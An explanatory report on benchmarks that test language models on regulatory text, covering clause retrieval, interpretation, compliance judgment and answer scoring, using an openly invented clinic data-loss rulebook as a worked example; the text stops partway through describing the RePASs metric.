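# Testing language models on regulatory text: finding clauses, interpreting them, producing compliant solutions and judging compliance

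## Regulatory text and what the benchmarks ask of a model

A regulatory benchmark is a fixed set of questions about laws, rulebooks or policies, with answers its makers treat as correct. Researchers put the questions to a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, and count how often it answers correctly. Some questions only require the model to identify the rule that governs a situation. Others require it to explain what the rule means, say what someone should do to comply, or judge whether a company has broken it.

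Such tests attract interest partly because the work is expensive. *CUAD* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) reports that lawyers at large US firms bill roughly $500 to $900 an hour, and that many law firms spend about half their time reviewing contracts. Compliance staff in finance do comparable work. According to *Automated Regulatory Compliance Question Answering in Financial Services with Domain-Adapted Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Deußer, Pillai and colleagues, 2026), the typical question requires finding and reconciling a handful of facts scattered across chapters, which is slow, and expensive when someone misses a provision.

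Virgolin, Haszprunar and Regenold (2026) write in *Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?* that a regulatory mistake in medicines and medical devices can harm patients or delay their access to treatment. They also found that buyers cannot assume a specialist product is good, since only two of five assistants built or adapted for questions on the EU's AI Act consistently beat off-the-shelf models with a search tool.

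### The parts of a rule

In this report, a clause is a numbered unit of a law, rulebook or policy that can be cited on its own, such as an article, section or paragraph. Most operative clauses impose an obligation (a bank must keep records), a prohibition (it must not warn a suspect) or a permission (it may rely on another bank's checks). Conditions determine when a clause applies, and exceptions exclude some cases. Definitions give ordinary words a special meaning, and cross-references bring in text from elsewhere.

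These parts are seldom in the same place, which makes the text hard for both people and machines to read. Deußer and colleagues observe that the conditions on an obligation routinely appear in another passage, and that clauses in different chapters often have nearly the same wording but a different scope. Matching the words of a question to those of a clause is therefore an unreliable way to tell which clause applies.

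Delegation spreads the text further, because a legislature passes a statute and leaves the details to a ministry, which may leave the finer details to an agency. In *Citation-Closure Retrieval and Per-Rule Attribution for Real-World Regulatory Compliance Question Answering*, Ju and Lee (2026) built their benchmark, RegOps-Bench, on 12 Korean documents, most of them about state research funding. The documents contain 718 articles on five tiers, from statute to practitioner's manual. A phrase such as "as prescribed by the Presidential Decree" refers the reader to the tier below. One answer may need a duty from the statute, conditions from the decree and a numerical threshold from an administrative notice. Ju and Lee therefore treat the complete set of governing articles as the target, since an answer that leaves one out can be wrong even if every sentence in it is true.

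Some of the difficulty is deliberate. Drafters write "reasonable" or "appropriate" because they cannot list every case in advance, and regulators and courts later settle what the words require. Article 33 of the EU's 2016 General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) mixes vague and exact terms in a single sentence. An organisation must report a personal data breach to the supervisory authority "without undue delay and, where feasible, not later than 72 hours" after becoming aware of it, unless the breach is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk. Even the 72-hour limit depends on how "aware" is interpreted. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, devotes a subsection of its guidelines to that word (EDPB, 2022).

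Rules also change after a benchmark is written. Virgolin and colleagues based their questions on the AI Act as it stood on 1 May 2026. An amending law, the AI Omnibus, brought new deadlines and prohibitions into force on 27 July, so an assistant that followed the newest text could lose marks on any question the amendment affected.

### An invented rulebook and a clinic

The following rulebook and case are invented, and serve as the worked example from here on. Three clauses matter:

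- **Section 2.** "Data loss" includes loss of access to data.
- **Section 4.** A licence holder must report a data loss within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, unless it is unlikely to harm anyone.
- **Section 9.** A holder with fewer than ten staff has 120 hours.

A clinic with eight staff holds a licence. On Monday at 09:00 it finds its patient records locked. It reports this on Friday at 09:00, 96 hours later.

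Section 2 gives "loss" a broader meaning than the everyday one, so the clinic has a duty to report even though nothing has vanished from its computers. Section 4 sets a deadline of Thursday at 09:00. Its exception does not apply, because a clinic that cannot look up allergies or current medication may well harm someone. Under section 4 alone, the report is a day late, but section 9 gives a clinic of this size until Saturday at 09:00, so the report is on time. Section 4 does not mention section 9, so a reader who stops at section 4 gets the wrong answer and can cite a genuine rule to support it.

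Section 4 is a simplified version of the GDPR's Article 33. Section 2 also has a real counterpart in a summary by the EDPB (2025), which lists loss of access to personal data as one form of breach, alongside disclosure and alteration. Section 9 is made up.

### Four tasks

The same rulebook and clinic can supply a question for each of four tasks. Clause retrieval means finding the clauses in a body of rules that bear on a question. Interpretation means stating what a given clause requires, permits or forbids, and when it applies. Solution generation means producing a plan, text, program or action that achieves a goal and satisfies the rules. Compliance judgment means deciding whether a described situation satisfies a given rule. The model's answer in this last task is a verdict, which may be a word such as "complies" or "violates" or a score from 1 to 5. The gold answer is the one the benchmark's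 makers treat as correct.

| Task | Question to the model | Gold answer |
|---|---|---|
| Clause retrieval | Which clauses bear on whether the clinic reported in time? | Sections 2, 4 and 9 |
| Interpretation | Who gets the 120 hours in section 9, and when do they start? | Holders with fewer than ten staff; on becoming aware of the loss |
| Solution generation | It is Monday, 09:00. Draft a response plan for the clinic that satisfies the rulebook. | Any workable plan that gets the report in by Saturday, 09:00 |
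| Compliance judgment | The clinic reported on Friday at 09:00. Did it comply? | Complies |

Some benchmarks count three tasks. *POLIS-Bench* (Yang, Yao and colleagues, 2025), a test on Chinese and English government policies, treats retrieval and interpretation as one. This is reasonable because an official who asks what a policy requires wants the passage and its meaning together. But a model can find a clause and misread it. For example, it might cite section 9 but add the 120 hours to the 72, which would give the clinic until the following Tuesday, or it might apply section 9 to a clinic with exactly ten staff. A single mark for the merged task would not distinguish these errors from a failure to find section 9. The distinction matters for improving the model, because better search does not correct a misreading.

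Lawyers already make a similar distinction. *LegalBench* (Guha, Nyarko and colleagues, 2023) adopts the steps that American law schools teach (spot the issue, recall the rule, apply it, conclude) and separates recalling a rule from applying it and from interpreting a text. *A Survey of Large Language Models for Law* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2023), whose current version covers work up to July 2026, also distinguishes whether a system has found relevant text, whether that text has legal force in the place and at the time in question, and whether it supports the particular claim. For example, a repealed version of section 9 would be highly relevant to the clinic but would have no legal force. Studies often measure only one of the three.

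### What a benchmark item contains

An item is one question with everything needed to mark the answer. For a compliance judgment on the clinic, the item contains the facts, the question, the gold answer "complies" and the gold clauses, sections 2, 4 and 9. Gold clauses are the complete set of clauses that the makers say an answer must rest on. Zheng, Guha and colleagues (2025) released Housing Statute QA, a collection on US housing law, in *A Reasoning-Focused Legal Retrieval Benchmark*. Each of its items has a yes/no question about one state, the answer, and up to ten statutes that support the answer.

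Each of the 110 open-ended items by Virgolin and colleagues has a reference answer, a list of articles to cite, a difficulty estimate and up to five criteria that a correct answer must meet. An easy item requires the AI Act's definition of "risk" and one citation. A hard one describes a private contractor that runs a region's gas supply, adapts a vendor's AI system and puts it into service under its own brand. The model must identify which provisions classify the system and the contractor, and determine that a certain impact assessment does not apply to this use. The answer should cite six provisions.

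A few lines of code can mark a verdict of "complies" but not an interpretation, because the same correct answer can be worded as "five days from discovery" or "120 hours after becoming aware". Most benchmark-makers use an LLM judge for these answers, which is a language model that marks another model's written answer. The judge used by Virgolin and colleagues passes or fails each criterion separately, whereas the judge in POLIS-Bench compares the whole answer with a reference and returns "correct" or "incorrect". The marking has to catch what Yang and colleagues call "false success", an answer that reads well but departs from the intent of the provisions or oversteps a limit in them. An example would be a well-written paragraph explaining that the clinic missed its 72-hour deadline.

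### What the model gets to read

A score means little until one knows what text the model had in front of it. There are three main input conditions.

In a closed-book test, the model gets no rule text and must answer from what it learned in training. The invented rulebook is not in any model's training data, so a right verdict on the clinic would be luck. A model that has learned the GDPR's 72-hour deadline might well apply it and answer "late". Closed-book answers can be good when the law is real and widely discussed.

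The tester can give the model the gold clauses, in this case sections 2, 4 and 9, so that it only has to read and apply them. Researchers often call this the oracle condition.

The remaining condition is retrieval by search, usually through retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). A search step compares the question with passages from the rulebook and fetches the highest-ranked ones, which the model then uses to answer. Zheng and colleagues explain that legal developers adopted RAG because models invent facts and because the law changes while a trained model's knowledge stays fixed. If the search returns sections 2 and 4 but not section 9, even a careful reader will judge the clinic late.

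Asking models the same questions under several conditions shows why they fail. *FDARxBench* (Xiong, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) did this for ten models with questions on US drug labels, which are regulatory documents though not rules. On factual questions, the models averaged 22% closed-book, around 80% with the gold passages, and 53% with the entire label, which contains those passages. Most of the failures on the full label therefore come from difficulty finding the evidence in a long document.

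By contrast, access to statutes helped little on German law exams. In *GPBam*, Zubaer, Wendlinger and colleagues (2026) had models write full legal opinions on 81 practice cases and marked them out of 100. For the seven models tested with statutes, search added at most 4.1 points over having no statutes, and supplying the provisions cited in the reference solution added only 2 to 6. Without statutes, scores across 32 models ranged from about 5 to 76. Access to the text therefore closes little of the gap between weak and strong models, because writing the opinion also takes other skills.

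Comparing the conditions can also show that a test measures the wrong thing. *Annotated Surrogate Retrieval for Polish Statutory Law (2026)* reports scores on 300 three-option exam questions of 92.7% closed-book, 94.3% with the gold article and 96.3% with its own search method. Neither of the first two scores differs significantly from the third. The model could eliminate wrong options without consulting the law, and a tester who had run only the search condition might have attributed the 96.3% to search.

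### From contract clauses to regulations

This line of work starts with CUAD, a 2021 dataset of 510 commercial contracts. Law students, checked by experienced lawyers, labelled 13,101 clauses of 41 types, such as renewal terms and uncapped liability, and a model had to highlight the right passages. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguished this search for "needles in a haystack" from counselling, where a senior lawyer explains what a clause means for the client's business. CUAD tests only the search. When the best model at the time was set to catch 80% of the relevant clauses, more than half of what it highlighted was irrelevant. The labels were also expensive to produce. Students trained for 70 to 100 hours before they began, and Hendrycks and colleagues valued the dataset at over $2 million.

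Newer models could learn a task from a few examples in the prompt, so test-makers no longer needed thousands of labelled cases for each task. This let Guha and colleagues cover a wide range of tasks in LegalBench (2023), which has 162 tasks from 36 sources, many of them written by legal professionals. LegalBench reuses some of CUAD's labels, as does *ContractEval* (2025), which tests current models on CUAD's clause-finding task.

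Benchmarks that tie each question to particular clauses of public rules multiplied in 2025 and 2026. Housing Statute QA pairs 6,853 questions with a pool of about 1.8 million passages of state law. POLIS-Bench followed in November 2025, and RegOps-Bench in May 2026 with 231 questions developed from a Korean funding agency's real enquiries. *OmniCompliance-100K* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) is the largest collection of real cases. It used a web-searching AI agent to find enforcement actions, court rulings and moderation decisions, and matched 106,009 cases to 12,985 rules from 74 regulations and policies.

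Tests of language models on regulatory text are still immature, but Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) note in *Verdict Without the Rule* that compliance systems built on these models are already in production and making decisions with legal consequences. They used cases from OmniCompliance-100K to test whether a model's verdict changes when the rule it is given changes, which an accuracy score doesn't show.

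## Testing whether a model finds the right clauses

In a retrieval test, a system receives a question and a body of rules and returns a list of clauses, usually ranked from most to least relevant. A short program can compare this list with the gold clauses, since there is no prose to mark. Before scoring, the tester has to make the hard decisions about which rules to search, how much text counts as one clause, how to determine the gold clauses, and which metric to report.

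These tests usually evaluate a search component, not a chatbot. BM25, a formula from the 1990s, ranks passages by the words they share with the question and gives rare words more weight. An embedding model turns the question and each passage into lists of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists even if their wording differs. A reranker processes the question together with each of the top candidates and sorts them again. Many of the stronger systems combine these methods.

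### The rules to search

*RIRAG* (Gokhan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced ObliQA, a test on financial rules. It covers 40 documents from Abu Dhabi Global Market, a financial free zone with its own regulator. The documents contain about 640,000 words, and Deußer and colleagues count 13,705 passages in them. Housing Statute QA is over a hundred times larger, and for a question about one state's housing law, a model has to find the relevant passages among those from other states' laws.

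Test-makers can also add rules that look relevant but don't apply to the question, as Ju and Lee did in RegOps-Bench. Seven of its 12 Korean documents govern research funding, and two cover value-added tax, which comes up in questions about costs. The other three, a general science and technology act with its decree and rules, share much of the vocabulary but are legally out of scope. The clinic's case would be harder in the same way if the collection also included another regulator's rulebook with its own clause on data loss.

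### The unit returned

The largest unit is a whole document. Butler, Butler and Malec (2025) use it in parts of *The Massive Legal Embedding Benchmark (MLEB)*, a set of ten retrieval tests. In one test, the system is given the long title of an Irish act (the sentence at the front that states its purpose) and has to find the act. This measures whether a system can find the right statute, but not whether it can find the right section within it.

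Most tests on public rules use articles or paragraphs as the unit, and the choice can greatly affect scores. Ju and Lee give credit for the right article, even if the answer cites the wrong paragraph within it. When they required the exact unit in the gold set, citation scores fell from 54.9 to 38.1 out of 100 for their own system and from 46.7 to 29.0 for a plain search-and-answer system.

The smallest unit in use is the character. In LegalBench-RAG (Pipitone and Alami, 2024), the gold answer is a span of characters, and recall and precision are measured in characters. The benchmark draws on four older datasets, including CUAD, and Butler and colleagues criticise it for covering little beyond US contracts. Character scoring shows how much surplus text a system returns. If the gold span in section 4 of the invented rulebook is the 39 characters "within 72 hours of becoming aware of it", a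 system that returns the whole 119-character section gets full recall but a precision of 0.33. A system that returns only the gold span gets full marks on both, although it leaves out the exception for harmless losses. That may be what a lawyer wants when searching a contract, but in a rulebook the words next to the answer often decide whether it applies.

### How the gold clauses come about

The easiest method is to start with a clause and write a question about it. Gokhan and colleagues gave GPT-4 one or more passages containing obligations and had it write a question about them. Those passages became the gold passages for that question. The researchers used a small model to check whether one text follows from another and removed the pairs that did not fit. This left 27,869 questions, 21,187 of them with a single gold passage. Experts from the Abu Dhabi regulator checked 991 questions and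 accepted all of them as questions a firm would ask. They rated 87% of the attached passages relevant, 9% indirectly relevant, and under 4% irrelevant.

This kind of check finds passages wrongly marked as gold, but not valid passages that the gold set is missing. Deußer and colleagues encountered such omissions in ObliQA when they looked for similar but wrong passages to train their search model on. A passage that closely resembles the gold one is often a second valid answer, but a system that returns it gets no credit.

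Human annotators can mark the relevant clauses. For *Legal-DC*, Li, Lan and colleagues (2026) had a language model write ten question-answer pairs for each of 480 Chinese legal documents. Annotators with legal training removed trivial and inaccurate pairs and marked the supporting clauses, and a second group checked the work. Agreement on the clauses was high, at 0.91 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. However, the annotators looked for support only within the document each question came from, so they would have missed relevant clauses in other laws.

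One of MLEB's tests uses real questions that Australian taxpayers posted on the tax office's forum. The gold passage for each question comes from the official guidance that an accountant or tax official linked in reply. Both the questions and the gold passages come from people with a stake in getting the answer right, although one link per question may not give a complete answer.

The clearest example of bad labels is AILA Statutes, a dataset in the legal section of MTEB, a widely used ranking of embedding models. Its makers took the facts of Indian Supreme Court cases and labelled the statutes that lawyers had cited in each case as relevant. They said that using legal experts would have required "a significant amount of financial resources and time". Butler and colleagues inspected the pairs of case facts and statutes and found that many were unrelated, though they give no count.

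The reason is that lawyers cite law for many purposes. Butler and Butler (2026) illustrate this in *Legal RAG Bench* with *Donoghue v Stevenson*, a case about a woman who fell ill after drinking ginger beer with a snail in it. Courts around the world still cite it in disputes with quite different facts. If the clinic appealed against a fine, its lawyers might cite a section on time limits for appeals. AILA's method would make that section a gold clause for a question about locked patient records. It would leave out section 9 if nobody had cited it, and a search that found section 9 would lose marks.

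### The metrics

Suppose a search on the clinic's case returns sections 4, 2, 7 and 5, in that order. The gold clauses are sections 2, 4 and 9.

Recall at k is the share of the gold clauses that appear among the first k results. Two of the three are there, so recall at 4 is 2/3. Precision is the share of the returned clauses that are gold, here 2/4, or 1/2. Average precision also takes the order into account. At each rank where a gold clause appears, one works out the precision up to that point. One then adds these values and divides by the number of gold clauses, so that a clause the search never found counts as zero:

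(1/1 + 2/2 + 0) / 3 = 2/3

If the model had returned the same four sections in the order 7, 5, 4, 2, recall and precision would be unchanged, but average precision would be (1/3 + 2/4 + 0) / 3, or 0.28. Mean average precision (MAP) is the mean of average precision over all questions.

Without section 9, the one missing clause, a reader will wrongly judge the clinic's report late, even though scores of two thirds look respectable.

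Suppose another search returns sections 7, 9, 4 and 2. The first result is useless, but the list contains everything needed to reach the right verdict. The table compares the two lists on commonly used metrics.

| Metric | What it measures | 4, 2, 7, 5 | 7, 9, 4, 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall at 4 | Share of gold clauses found | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| Precision at 4 | Share of results that are gold | 0.50 | 0.75 |
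| Average precision | Precision at each gold clause, averaged | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| Reciprocal rank | 1 divided by the rank of the first gold clause | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| nDCG at 4 | Credit for each gold clause, less at lower ranks | 0.77 | 0.73 |
| Full coverage | Whether every gold clause is there | 0 | 1 |

MLEB's main metric is nDCG (normalised discounted cumulative gain), in which a gold clause at rank r scores 1/log₂(r + 1) and the total is divided by the highest total possible. The list that leads to the wrong verdict scores higher on nDCG, average precision and reciprocal rank. These metrics suit a person who scans search results from the top and stops at the first good one, but a language model receives the whole list. Order still has some effect because, as Deußer and colleagues point out, models attend most to what comes first, but no ordering makes up for a missing clause.

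Gokhan and colleagues chose recall at 10 as ObliQA's main metric for a similar reason. They want the search step to retrieve as much of the relevant text as possible and leave the answering model to ignore the rest. Papers may define recall differently, however. Li and colleagues use it for the share of questions where the target content appears in the top k results. That works when a question has one target, but it doesn't specify how to score a search that finds two of three relevant clauses.

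### Results on ObliQA

On ObliQA's public test questions, BM25, a formula for matching words, found 76.1% of the gold passages in its top ten results. The best of the six retrievers that Gokhan and colleagues tried, an embedding model with several billion parameters and a few example questions to imitate, found 79.5%. Two smaller neural models did worse than BM25. BM25 probably came so close to the best because GPT-4 was given the gold passage when it wrote each question and likely reused some of its wording.

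Later systems improved on this by mixing methods. In *AUEB-Archimedes at RIRAG-2025*, Chasandras, Chlapanis and Androutsopoulos (2024) combined BM25 with two commercial embedding models, one for law and one for finance, and reached 81.1%. They chose the weights by trying a few combinations on the same test questions, which inflates the result a little. Their run of BM25 alone on the public test scored 69.9%, six points below the original figure for the same method, so even the simplest baseline's score depends on its setup.

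A competition then tested systems on 446 questions that the teams had not seen. *Shared Task RIRAG-2025* (Gokhan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the best team found 78.7% of the gold passages. Chasandras and colleagues, who had added a reranker by then, found 69.4%. The published results also list BM25 at 76.1%, which would put it ahead of 12 of the 13 teams with valid results on the hidden questions. The organisers most likely copied this figure from the public test, because both it and the MAP score are identical to the ones reported there.

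In 2026 Deußer and colleagues found a more basic problem, which is that ObliQA's training and test questions come from overlapping sets of documents. A model trained on one question from a document may already have seen the passage that answers a test question. They split the documents again so that none appears in both sets. On the new evaluation questions, BM25 scored 67.8% and E5-large-v2, a general-purpose embedding model, scored 75.8%. Their own system, which combines BM25 with a small legal language model they trained for the task, scored 77.4%. The small model scored only 25.6% before that training, so knowing legal vocabulary does not by itself make a model good at search. The system's lead over E5-large-v2 is narrow, and they used the same evaluation questions to decide how long to train.

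The new division also made the test easier in one respect. It excluded questions whose gold passages fell on different sides, which removed 989 question-passage pairs and raised the share of questions with a single gold passage.

### Questions that need several passages

Search does worst on questions with several gold passages. *Grounded Answers from Multi-Passage Regulations* (Gokhan and Briscoe, 2025) builds a test, ObliQA-MP, from such questions. Gokhan and Briscoe collected 13,191 of them, old and new, and had GPT-4.1 judge whether each attached passage answered the question directly, gave related context, or had no connection. It judged 20% of the passages unconnected, although these had passed the earlier automatic filter. Only 14% answered the question directly. They kept the 2,976 questions, fewer than a quarter, that had at least two connected passages, one of them a direct answer.

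BM25's recall at 10 dropped to 56.1% on this set, while the best system reached 64.0%. That system learns to rank passages from several signals, including shared words, the scores of other search methods, and each passage's position in the network of cross-references. Removing the network signals from a slightly weaker version lowered its nDCG from 0.61 to 0.53, which suggests that links between clauses help find text that a search based on the question's wording would miss.

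| Question set | System | Recall at 10 | MAP at 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ObliQA, public test | BM25, Gokhan and colleagues | 76.1 | 62.4 |
| ObliQA, public test | Three methods combined, Chasandras and colleagues | 81.1 | 69.0 |
| ObliQA, hidden test | Best team in the 2025 competition | 78.7 | 66.3 |
| ObliQA, new division | BM25, Deußer and colleagues | 67.8 | – |
| ObliQA, new division | Trained model with BM25, Deußer and colleagues | 77.4 | – |
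| ObliQA-MP | BM25, Gokhan and Briscoe | 56.1 | 45.4 |
| ObliQA-MP | Learned ranking, Gokhan and Briscoe | 64.0 | 51.2 |

Scores are comparable only within one question set. Part of the drop on ObliQA-MP may also come from the labels. Gokhan and Briscoe print a sample item about what a fund manager must monitor. One of its two gold passages sets out that duty. The other requires financial institutions to have procedures for complying with a different set of regulations, and GPT-4.1 noted that this passage does not mention fund managers. A search that returns only the first passage finds what the fund manager needs but gets a recall of 1/2. Gokhan and Briscoe also state that they did not check whether the gold passages are enough to answer each question fully.

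### Finding the complete set

The verdict on the clinic depended on finding every relevant clause, and RegOps-Bench is the test that puts the most emphasis on this requirement. Ju and Lee started with 56 questions from the Korean funding agency's official FAQ. A Gemini model then wrote more questions in the voice of a researcher or administrator with a particular problem, and 175 of these passed the filters, bringing the total to 231.

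Each question has one of four difficulty levels, based on its gold articles rather than its wording. A level 1 question rests on one article with no conditions. A level 2 question adds a condition or a second article. At level 3, the articles may be in different documents, or there may be four or more. A level 4 question has a condition and also draws on more than one document, involves a sanction, or has a similar complication.

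Four fixed rules determine the gold articles:

1. Each question gets the main document for its subject, by default the standards on how grant money may be spent.
2. Where parallel provisions exist for government institutes, universities, other non-profits and companies, all of them count, as does any provision that one of them incorporates by reference.
3. A question about exceptions gets Article 73 of the spending standards, which lists what needs prior approval.
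4. A question about sanctions gets the articles on settling accounts and on disallowed spending.

Anyone who applies the rules gets the same gold articles, and the makers can run the rules again after an amendment. Two experts in research administration reviewed the rules before practitioners checked a sample of the questions.

The risk is that the rules label some articles relevant whether or not they apply to the case. A similar rule for the clinic's rulebook might label every clause that changes a deadline as gold for every question about a deadline. Section 9 would then always be gold for these questions, which is right for a clinic with eight staff but wrong for a hospital with 500, where a competent adviser would quickly dismiss it.

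RegOps-Bench shows evidence of this. Four practitioners each reviewed the same 60 questions, of which 47 were machine-written and 13 official. No two of them agreed that an article was missing from any question's gold set, which is a good result for completeness. But for 12 questions, all machine-written, at least two agreed that the gold set contained articles it did not need. A system can therefore lose recall for leaving out an article that practitioners would also leave out. Article 73 accounts for 65 of the 844 gold citations, so a system could also gain marks by adding it whenever a question seems to involve an exception.

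Fixed rules also repeat a mistake across many items, while a human annotator's slip usually affects only one. Before release, an automatic audit found that paragraph numbers from one article had been wrongly included in references to another, and it corrected the error in 38% of the items. Because these errors came from the same fault, a single correction could repair them all.

Ju and Lee also built a search method, RefWalk, that uses the citations between articles. It first extracts the question's topic and conditions, such as who is asking, the amount of money and the timing. After an initial search, it follows the references and delegations in the top ten articles one step and adds what it finds to the candidates. A reranker then sorts the candidates three times, once with the original question, once with the extracted topic and conditions, and once with a mixture of both. Each article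 keeps its best rank, so an article that ranks high in only one sort stays near the top.

RefWalk found 63.8% of the gold articles in its top ten, against 55.9% for plain embedding search and 34.8% for BM25. It found the complete set for 45.9% of the questions. The average conceals a steep decline:

| Level | Questions | Gold articles, average | Recall at 10, embedding search | Recall at 10, RefWalk | Full coverage, embedding search | Full coverage, RefWalk |
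|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 | 1.3 | 86.5 | 90.6 | 85.4 | 89.6 |
| 2 | 81 | 2.2 | 64.0 | 73.3 | 48.1 | 59.3 |
| 3 | 45 | 5.7 | 35.2 | 44.0 | 13.3 | 20.0 |
| 4 | 57 | 6.1 | 35.0 | 43.4 | 5.3 | 10.5 |

At level 4, RefWalk found everything for six of the 57 questions. These figures probably understate what is possible now. All the embedding-based systems used the same small embedding model (0.6 billion parameters) to keep the comparison fair. The whole corpus is about 478,000 tokens, so a model with a million-token context window could read it all at once, but Ju and Lee did not try that.

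The decline may also be steeper than in real enquiries. On the machine-written questions, the score for RefWalk's citations falls from 87 at level 1 to 30 at level 4. On the official FAQ questions, it stays between 47 and 56 at every level. This is weak evidence because there are only 9 to 26 official questions per level, but those questions also have fewer gold articles on average (2.2 against 4.1) and span multiple documents less often. A buyer interested in everyday enquiries should look at the results on the official questions separately.

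Finding an article is of little use if the answer leaves it out, so Ju and Lee also scored the articles that the final answer cites. They report F1, which is high only when precision and recall are both high. With a plain search-and-answer system, Qwen3.6-35B scored 46.7 and the much stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 46.2. RefWalk, which makes the model write each claim under the article it comes from, raised these scores to 54.9 and 54.6. The stronger model did no better with either system. When Qwen received only the gold articles, the plain system's score rose to 82.9, so most of the loss comes from the search.

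RefWalk scored 76.0 in that last condition, lower than the plain system, because it leaves out articles it already has. Ju and Lee accept this, arguing that a false citation is dangerous, whereas a missed one only makes the answer incomplete. That argument fits poorly with a benchmark designed around complete sets, because an answer on the clinic that cites only sections 2 and 4 is wrong even though it contains no false citation.

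Ju and Lee also ran the same systems on 100 questions about HIPAA, the US health privacy rules, whose structure is much flatter. Every method, including BM25, found at least 90% of the gold clauses, and RefWalk's citation score with Qwen3.6-35B was 85.3. They conclude that tests on flat rules no longer separate good systems from poor ones. That seems right, but a question's difficulty may depend as much on how many clauses the answer needs as on how many tiers of authority they come from. Under the HIPAA test's instructions, the model should cite one rule by default, which suggests that most of the questions rest on a single clause. Plain embedding search does nearly as well on single-article questions in the Korean test, with a recall of 86.5% against 90% on HIPAA.

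### When question and clause share few words

Someone at the clinic might ask, "We can't open our patient files. How long do we have to tell someone?" Section 2 refers to "loss of access to data" and section 9 to "a holder with fewer than ten staff". Neither phrase shares a significant word with the question. To find section 9, a search has to connect a deadline with the clinic's size, which the question doesn't mention.

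Zheng and colleagues designed their 2025 benchmark around this difficulty. Besides Housing Statute QA, it contains Bar Exam QA, which pairs questions from US bar exams with the court decisions and textbook passages that help to answer them. A bar exam question describes a situation involving particular people, while the passage states a general principle, so matching words is of limited use. Butler and Butler object that both collections have yes/no or multiple-choice answers, which a model can get right without the passage. This is a fair objection to the answer scores, but it does not affect the retrieval scores, which depend only on the passages found.

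MLEB includes 117 of the bar exam questions. In some of its other tests, a model must match questions put to the US Supreme Court with the court's rulings, or the facts of GDPR cases with the decisions. In October 2025, Butler and colleagues ranked 21 embedding models on MLEB. Kanon 2 Embedder came first with an average nDCG at 10 of 86.0 out of 100, just ahead of Voyage 3 Large at 85.7. A model's rank on general text was a poor guide to its rank on legal text. Gemini Embedding, then first on the general MTEB ranking, came seventh on MLEB, while Voyage 3.5, 23rd on MTEB, came third.

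Kanon 2 Embedder scored 91.5 on the three regulatory tests and 83.0 on the four judicial ones. Two of the three regulatory tests match the long title of an act with the act itself, and only the Australian tax test starts from a question that someone needed answered. The regulatory score therefore doesn't show that finding regulatory clauses is close to solved.

Butler and colleagues work for Isaacus, the company that makes the top-ranked model, Kanon 2 Embedder. They published their data and code so others can check the result. *GreenLeaf Law Embed Tiny* (2026), which presents a competing model, also ranks Kanon 2 first on MLEB, but with a different score of 81.9. It reports a score of 70.8 for OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large, eight points below the original figure, and the same score as the original for Voyage Law 2. Butler and colleagues note that Cohere's models are missing from the ranking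 because its terms of service forbid benchmarking. They also note that the terms of Voyage, Jina and Google by default opt some or all of their API users into sharing data for training, and that this data may well include the test questions.

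## Scoring written answers

Testers score written answers in four main ways. They measure how similar the answer is to a gold answer, check whether each sentence follows from the rules, have an LLM judge compare the answer with a gold answer, or have the judge decide whether the answer passes or fails each criterion on a list.

Two answers about the clinic show how much the choice matters. The question is whether the clinic complied by reporting on Friday at 09:00, and the gold answer reads:

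> The clinic complied. A licence holder must report a data loss within 72 hours of becoming aware of it (section 4), or within 120 hours if the holder has fewer than ten staff (section 9). Loss of access counts as data loss (section 2).

- **Copied answer:** "A licence holder must report a data loss within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, unless it is unlikely to harm anyone. The clinic did not comply."
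- **Short answer:** "Yes, with eight staff the clinic had 120 hours."

The copied answer quotes section 4 accurately and gets the verdict wrong. The short answer is right and gives the reason.

### Similarity to a gold answer

Cosine similarity compares the lists of numbers, or vectors, that an embedding model produces for two texts. It measures how closely the vectors, u and v, point in the same direction:

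cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ × ‖v‖)

The numerator multiplies the two vectors position by position and adds up the results. Dividing by the product of the vectors' lengths keeps the score between −1 and 1.

A vector that counts words can show the arithmetic, since a real embedding can't be worked out by hand. The copied answer scores 29 / (√67 × √34), or 0.61, against the gold answer. The short answer scores 7 / (√67 × √9), or 0.29. A trained embedding model would give different scores because it accounts for synonyms, but the copied answer would probably still score higher because it repeats so much of the gold text.

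Embedding-based metrics are bad at detecting changes to the small words that carry legal force. Baral (2026), in *LexFlip*, made 373 small edits to sentences from two Quebec statutes, such as swapping "must" and "may", and measured how far each metric's score fell. The scores of seven embedding-based metrics fell by only 2 to 4% of the gap between the score for an identical sentence and the score for an unrelated one.

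The bottom of the scale is also misleading because unrelated texts can score well above zero, so a similarity of 0.4 doesn't mean that an answer is 40% right. In *Optimizing Large Language Models for Causality Assessment in Pharmacovigilance* (2026), explanations of unrelated questions had a similarity of about 0.30 to 0.40. *JUDGEBERT* (2025) found the same problem with unrelated legal sentences and attributed it to their shared vocabulary.

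Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues (2026) compared similarity scores with an LLM judge's marks in *BenGER*, a benchmark of German exam cases. Sentence-embedding similarity correlated only weakly with the marks (0.28), while ROUGE, which counts shared words and phrases, reached 0.69. German exam answers follow a fixed template, which probably raises ROUGE's correlation. *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* (2026) found almost no correlation (−0.04) between cosine similarity and a judge's ratings on justifications for Romanian laws. POLIS-Bench also shows a gap between similarity and accuracy.

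Similarity scores averaged over many answers can separate strong systems from weak ones, but they can't be trusted to mark a single answer. On the largest set of BenGER cases, BERTScore, which compares embeddings word by word, ranked 12 systems almost exactly as the judge did (correlation 0.97).

### Checking each sentence against the rules

An entailment check uses a small model to estimate whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Such checks are much better at detecting reversed duties. When Baral ran one in both directions, reversing the duty lowered the score by 67% of the available distance. But these models are trained on many examples of negation and opposites, so they may be detecting the form of the edit more than its legal consequence.

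Gokhan and colleagues built RePASs (Regulatory Passage Answer Stability Score) from entailment checks. It needs no gold answer, only the source passages and the answer to be marked, and has three parts:

1. **Entailment score (E).** For each sentence of the answer, take the highest probability that any source sentence entails it. E is the average over the answer's sentences.
2. **Contradiction score (C).** Do the same with the probability of contradiction.
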